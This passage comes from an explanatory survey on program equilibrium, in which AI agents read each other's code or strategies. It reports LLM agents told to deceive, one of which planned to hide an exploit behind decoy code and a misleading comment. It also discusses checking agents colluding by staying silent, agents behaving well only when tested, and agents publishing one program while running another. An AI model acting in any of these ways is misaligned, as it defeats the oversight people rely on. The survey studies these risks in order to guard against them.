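In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair went through ten stages, and in each stage their programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, an agent saw its opponent's previous one. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. The game was either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players moved around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earned a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour made the opponent lose 2.

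Each agent was told either to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so knowing it could mislead its opponent where that helped. A second model, GPT-4o, then classified the tactics in each program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's previous program and rarely tried to exploit it. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency.

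Deception brought little reward. Deceptive and purely score-maximising agents took only moderate advantage of cooperative ones, and the deceptive agents did not clearly outscore their opponents. All three types scored highest when paired with a cooperative agent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe one deceptive agent in the Coin Game that noticed its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move, choose its own accordingly, and hide this calculation behind harmless-looking names, a decoy function and a comment describing the code as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. But the finished program has neither the decoy nor the comment, and the loop that predicts the opponent's move is easy to find.

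Everything a running program does follows from its code, so the code cannot be used to conceal behaviour as completely as an unfaithful reasoning trace can. A deceptive author can succeed only if the reader misunderstands the code. This protection therefore depends on how well the reader understands code and how much time it has to read it.

Program equilibrium is possible because programs can examine each other's current code. The agents seldom used this feature, and they used it much less after the first stage. Instead, they read the opponent's previous program between stages and rewrote their own. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to what the opponent had written before. This is closer to a repeated game with a very detailed record of past behaviour than to two programs that condition on each other.

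In a smaller test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that cooperated with similar programs, a much looser version of the exact-copy rule. The agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the round before. However, the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, and either strategy could produce much of this cooperation without any comparison of code.

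### Rules written in ordinary language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses no code. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source, analysing the code worked so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played randomly. Glass argues that if a language model is going to interpret the opponent's program anyway, players may as well submit a description of their strategy.

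In the game, the dictator either splits 60 units equally with the recipient or takes them all. A player values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Thirty units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

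Glass entered nine short strategies, and each acted as dictator towards every strategy, including itself.

| Strategy | Shares with | Shared with | Received a share from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who are not too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
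| Conditional cooperator | Those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Those who seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Those whose choices depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones, Selfish and Generous. Selfish saved 0.68 each time it refused to share, but only Generous shared with it. Generous came second to last, 11 points behind Mirror, mainly because three conditional strategies shared with Mirror but not with Generous. This accounts for 10.3 of the 11 points, and sharing with Selfish accounts for the other 0.7. Conditional cooperator and Intelligence took from Generous because it did not respond to how others behaved, and Cooperation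 coalition did so because Generous rewarded takers.

These rankings depend on which strategies take part and on the value of sharing. If players valued all 60 units equally, the recipient would gain exactly as much from a share as the dictator lost, and cooperation would produce no joint gains.

A strategy written in ordinary language can be paraphrased with little effect, unlike the exact-copy program, but readers may misinterpret it. Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether Intelligence counts as a strategy that reciprocates. If a reader mistakes a cooperative strategy for an uncooperative one, its author loses 3.43, while a dictator who shares by mistake loses only 0.68.

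The judge also had to settle questions that the strategies left open. When Mirror meets its own copy, each shares if the other would, so the text allows both to share or both to take. The judge chose sharing, and in a similar case it reasoned that reciprocal strategies are cooperative. A less charitable reader could choose taking. FairBot's definition settles the same question by requiring a proof before it cooperates.

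High agreement between the models does not show that the method would work with dishonest entrants. The nine strategies were short and plainly worded, the rules banned secret signals between strategies, and the judge had no stake in the result. An agent reading its counterpart's strategy would have a stake, and the counterpart would have a reason to write one the agent would misread.

### When programs learn only part of the rule

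Real agents will often know something about each other's rules without being able to read them in full. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a set of probabilities in place of its opponent's code. For example, a program might learn that there is a 70% chance that its opponent is a FairBot and a 30% chance that it always defects. The program works out which of these opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. It cooperates if their combined probability reaches a threshold, its level of caution. In this example, a FairBot whose threshold is 60% would cooperate, but one whose threshold is 80% would not.

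The experiments used eight programs, including FairBot, the two unconditional programs and several that simulate their opponents. The payoffs were 3 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed, from 0 to 1. One version made programs harder to tell apart when they behaved similarly, and the other when their code was similar.

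With full transparency, the game had equilibria in which everybody cooperated, others in which everybody defected, and one in which both players cooperated 61% of the time. To find out which would emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. A few of the underlying results depend on the open question about proof lengths, but under the opposite assumption 96% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

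With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly. For a caution threshold of 80% and programs distinguished by their behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a threshold of 50%, cooperation required a transparency of 0.14, or 0.07 when programs were distinguished by their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycled without settling.

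Some information is necessary partly because FairBot cooperates with only three of the eight programs in the library. If it had no information and treated all eight as equally likely, the probability of facing one of those three would be 37.5%, and FairBot would defect at any threshold above that. Information helps FairBots recognise each other and makes a player who switches to a defecting program more likely to face defection in return.

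These results come from eight hand-picked programs, and Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always helps. Language models are also far more complicated than any of these programs.

The cooperation may also be unwelcome. Some safety methods have AI agents check or challenge each other's work. If each agent gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both prefer that neither reports, then staying silent is mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and it is collusion against the people relying on those checks. Duclaux and colleagues present their results mainly as a warning about such collusion, and suggest that designers of oversight systems control how much the agents can learn about one another.

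### Revealing private information on conditions

Reading each other's rules does not solve the problem of private information. In the earlier bargaining example, a seller with a cost of 60 and a buyer with a value of 80 missed a profitable trade because neither could safely reveal their figure.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes programs that check what the counterpart's program would do with information before deciding what to reveal. The buyer's program could reveal its value of 80 only to a seller's program that reveals its cost in return and then trades at the midpoint. The two would trade at 70 and gain 10 each. If the seller's program would use the buyer's value to raise the price, the buyer's program would not reveal it.

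They illustrate this with two countries close to war over a territory. The first offers the second a share, and if the second refuses, they fight. Only the second knows whether its army is strong or weak. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and the second country wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one.

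If the first country thinks there is only a 20% chance that the second is strong, it does best to offer about 0.2. It then keeps 0.8 if the second is weak and gets 0.2 from a war if the second is strong, an average of 0.68. Offering 0.6 would avoid war but leave the first country with only 0.4. A strong opponent rejects the low offer and fights, even though both countries would do better with an agreement that gave the strong one slightly more than 0.6.

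If the second country is strong, it could let inspectors verify this, but they would also discover where its defences are weakest, and the first country could then attack there. So the second country may refuse inspection even though it wants the first to know its strength. Conditional disclosure solves this problem because the second country's program admits inspectors only if the first country's program commits to not attacking the weak point and to offering a share that reflects the army's true strength.

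DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they would get if the others punished them. This includes every efficient outcome, even in settings where Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that players who cannot verify each other's information cannot reach one. Disclosure has to be conditional because the threat of punishment may depend on keeping the punished player uninformed. A program that revealed its information to everyone could help a cheater defend itself or attack.

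The result assumes that players can prove their private information and cannot fake it. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it as an upper limit on what agents could achieve and say that current systems lack these abilities.

Even truthful disclosure can serve mainly the side that chooses what to disclose. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), player A picks the option with the best guaranteed payoff, and player B gets 2. If B truthfully reveals some information that raises the guaranteed payoff of A's other option, A switches and B gets 3. Both players gain here, but B will reveal only information that leads A to choices B prefers.

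### Can a readable cooperator be exploited?

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit programs that always cooperate. They defend this by arguing that many things count as unconditional cooperators without deserving anything in return. Their tongue-in-cheek example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not making its host sicker.

Unconditional cooperators can still survive among programs that defend themselves. In most of Duclaux and colleagues' simulated populations, they lived alongside FairBots because everyone cooperated and earned the same. But defectors can invade a population of only unconditional cooperators, whereas no program in the library earns more against a population of FairBots than FairBots earn against each other. FairBots are protected by the condition in their rule, and making a rule readable without such a condition leaves its owner open to exploitation.

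### Is the published rule the one that runs?

Tennenholtz assumed that the programs run on a shared device, so the program that the counterpart reads is also the one that chooses the move. If players could publish one program and run another, a selfish player would publish FairBot and run a program that defects, and the published program would then be cheap talk.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both players can always replace their program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the equilibria in which players don't randomise lead to the same outcomes as in the original game. In the one-shot dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. This holds however much else the players can learn about each other. For example, a high similarity score gives no protection if a defecting agent can obtain the same score.

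Testing an agent from outside deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell the tests from the real interaction. An agent that can tell them apart could behave well in every test and then behave differently in the real interaction.

A trusted platform could solve the problem by running exactly the files that the players exchanged. That is practical for short programs like the ones Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents wrote, but nobody can yet read a decision rule from the billions of numbers in a language model. A model could let a short program make a particular decision, and the other player could then rely on that program. The guarantee would not cover anything the model did outside the program, such as refusing to deliver the goods after a sale.

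### Which equilibrium will players reach?

Readable rules make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

Some equilibria are unequal, and a readable rule can enforce them as firmly as equal ones. Suppose one player submits a program that defects on a cooperating counterpart a quarter of the time, using a random number that both programs can see, and cooperates the rest of the time. If the counterpart's program doesn't meet these terms, the first program always defects. Accepting the terms earns the counterpart 2.25 points on average and refusing earns at most 1, so a selfish counterpart accepts, and the first player averages 3.5. If both players submit such a program, neither program meets the other's terms, so both defect and the players earn 1 each.

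Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot do not resolve such conflicts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that can renegotiate. If two programs would reach an outcome that is bad for both, they can agree to switch to one that both prefer. The analysis assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, which bargainers usually don't.

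The simulations show that the starting population can determine the result. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, however, agents that only maximised their score took over from any starting mixture.

Glass also found two stable outcomes when selection was strong. About 80% of random starting populations ended up with Mirror, Conditional cooperator and Cooperation coalition in equal proportions and almost no unconditional sharers. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected the unconditional sharers. Total welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes.

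The two enforcers, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, both share with cooperators and refuse selfish players, and each can read the other's rule perfectly. They still take from each other whenever they meet, because they disagree about how to treat a third party, the unconditional sharer. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional sharers because they reward selfish players, and Chivalry takes from anyone who takes from unconditional sharers.
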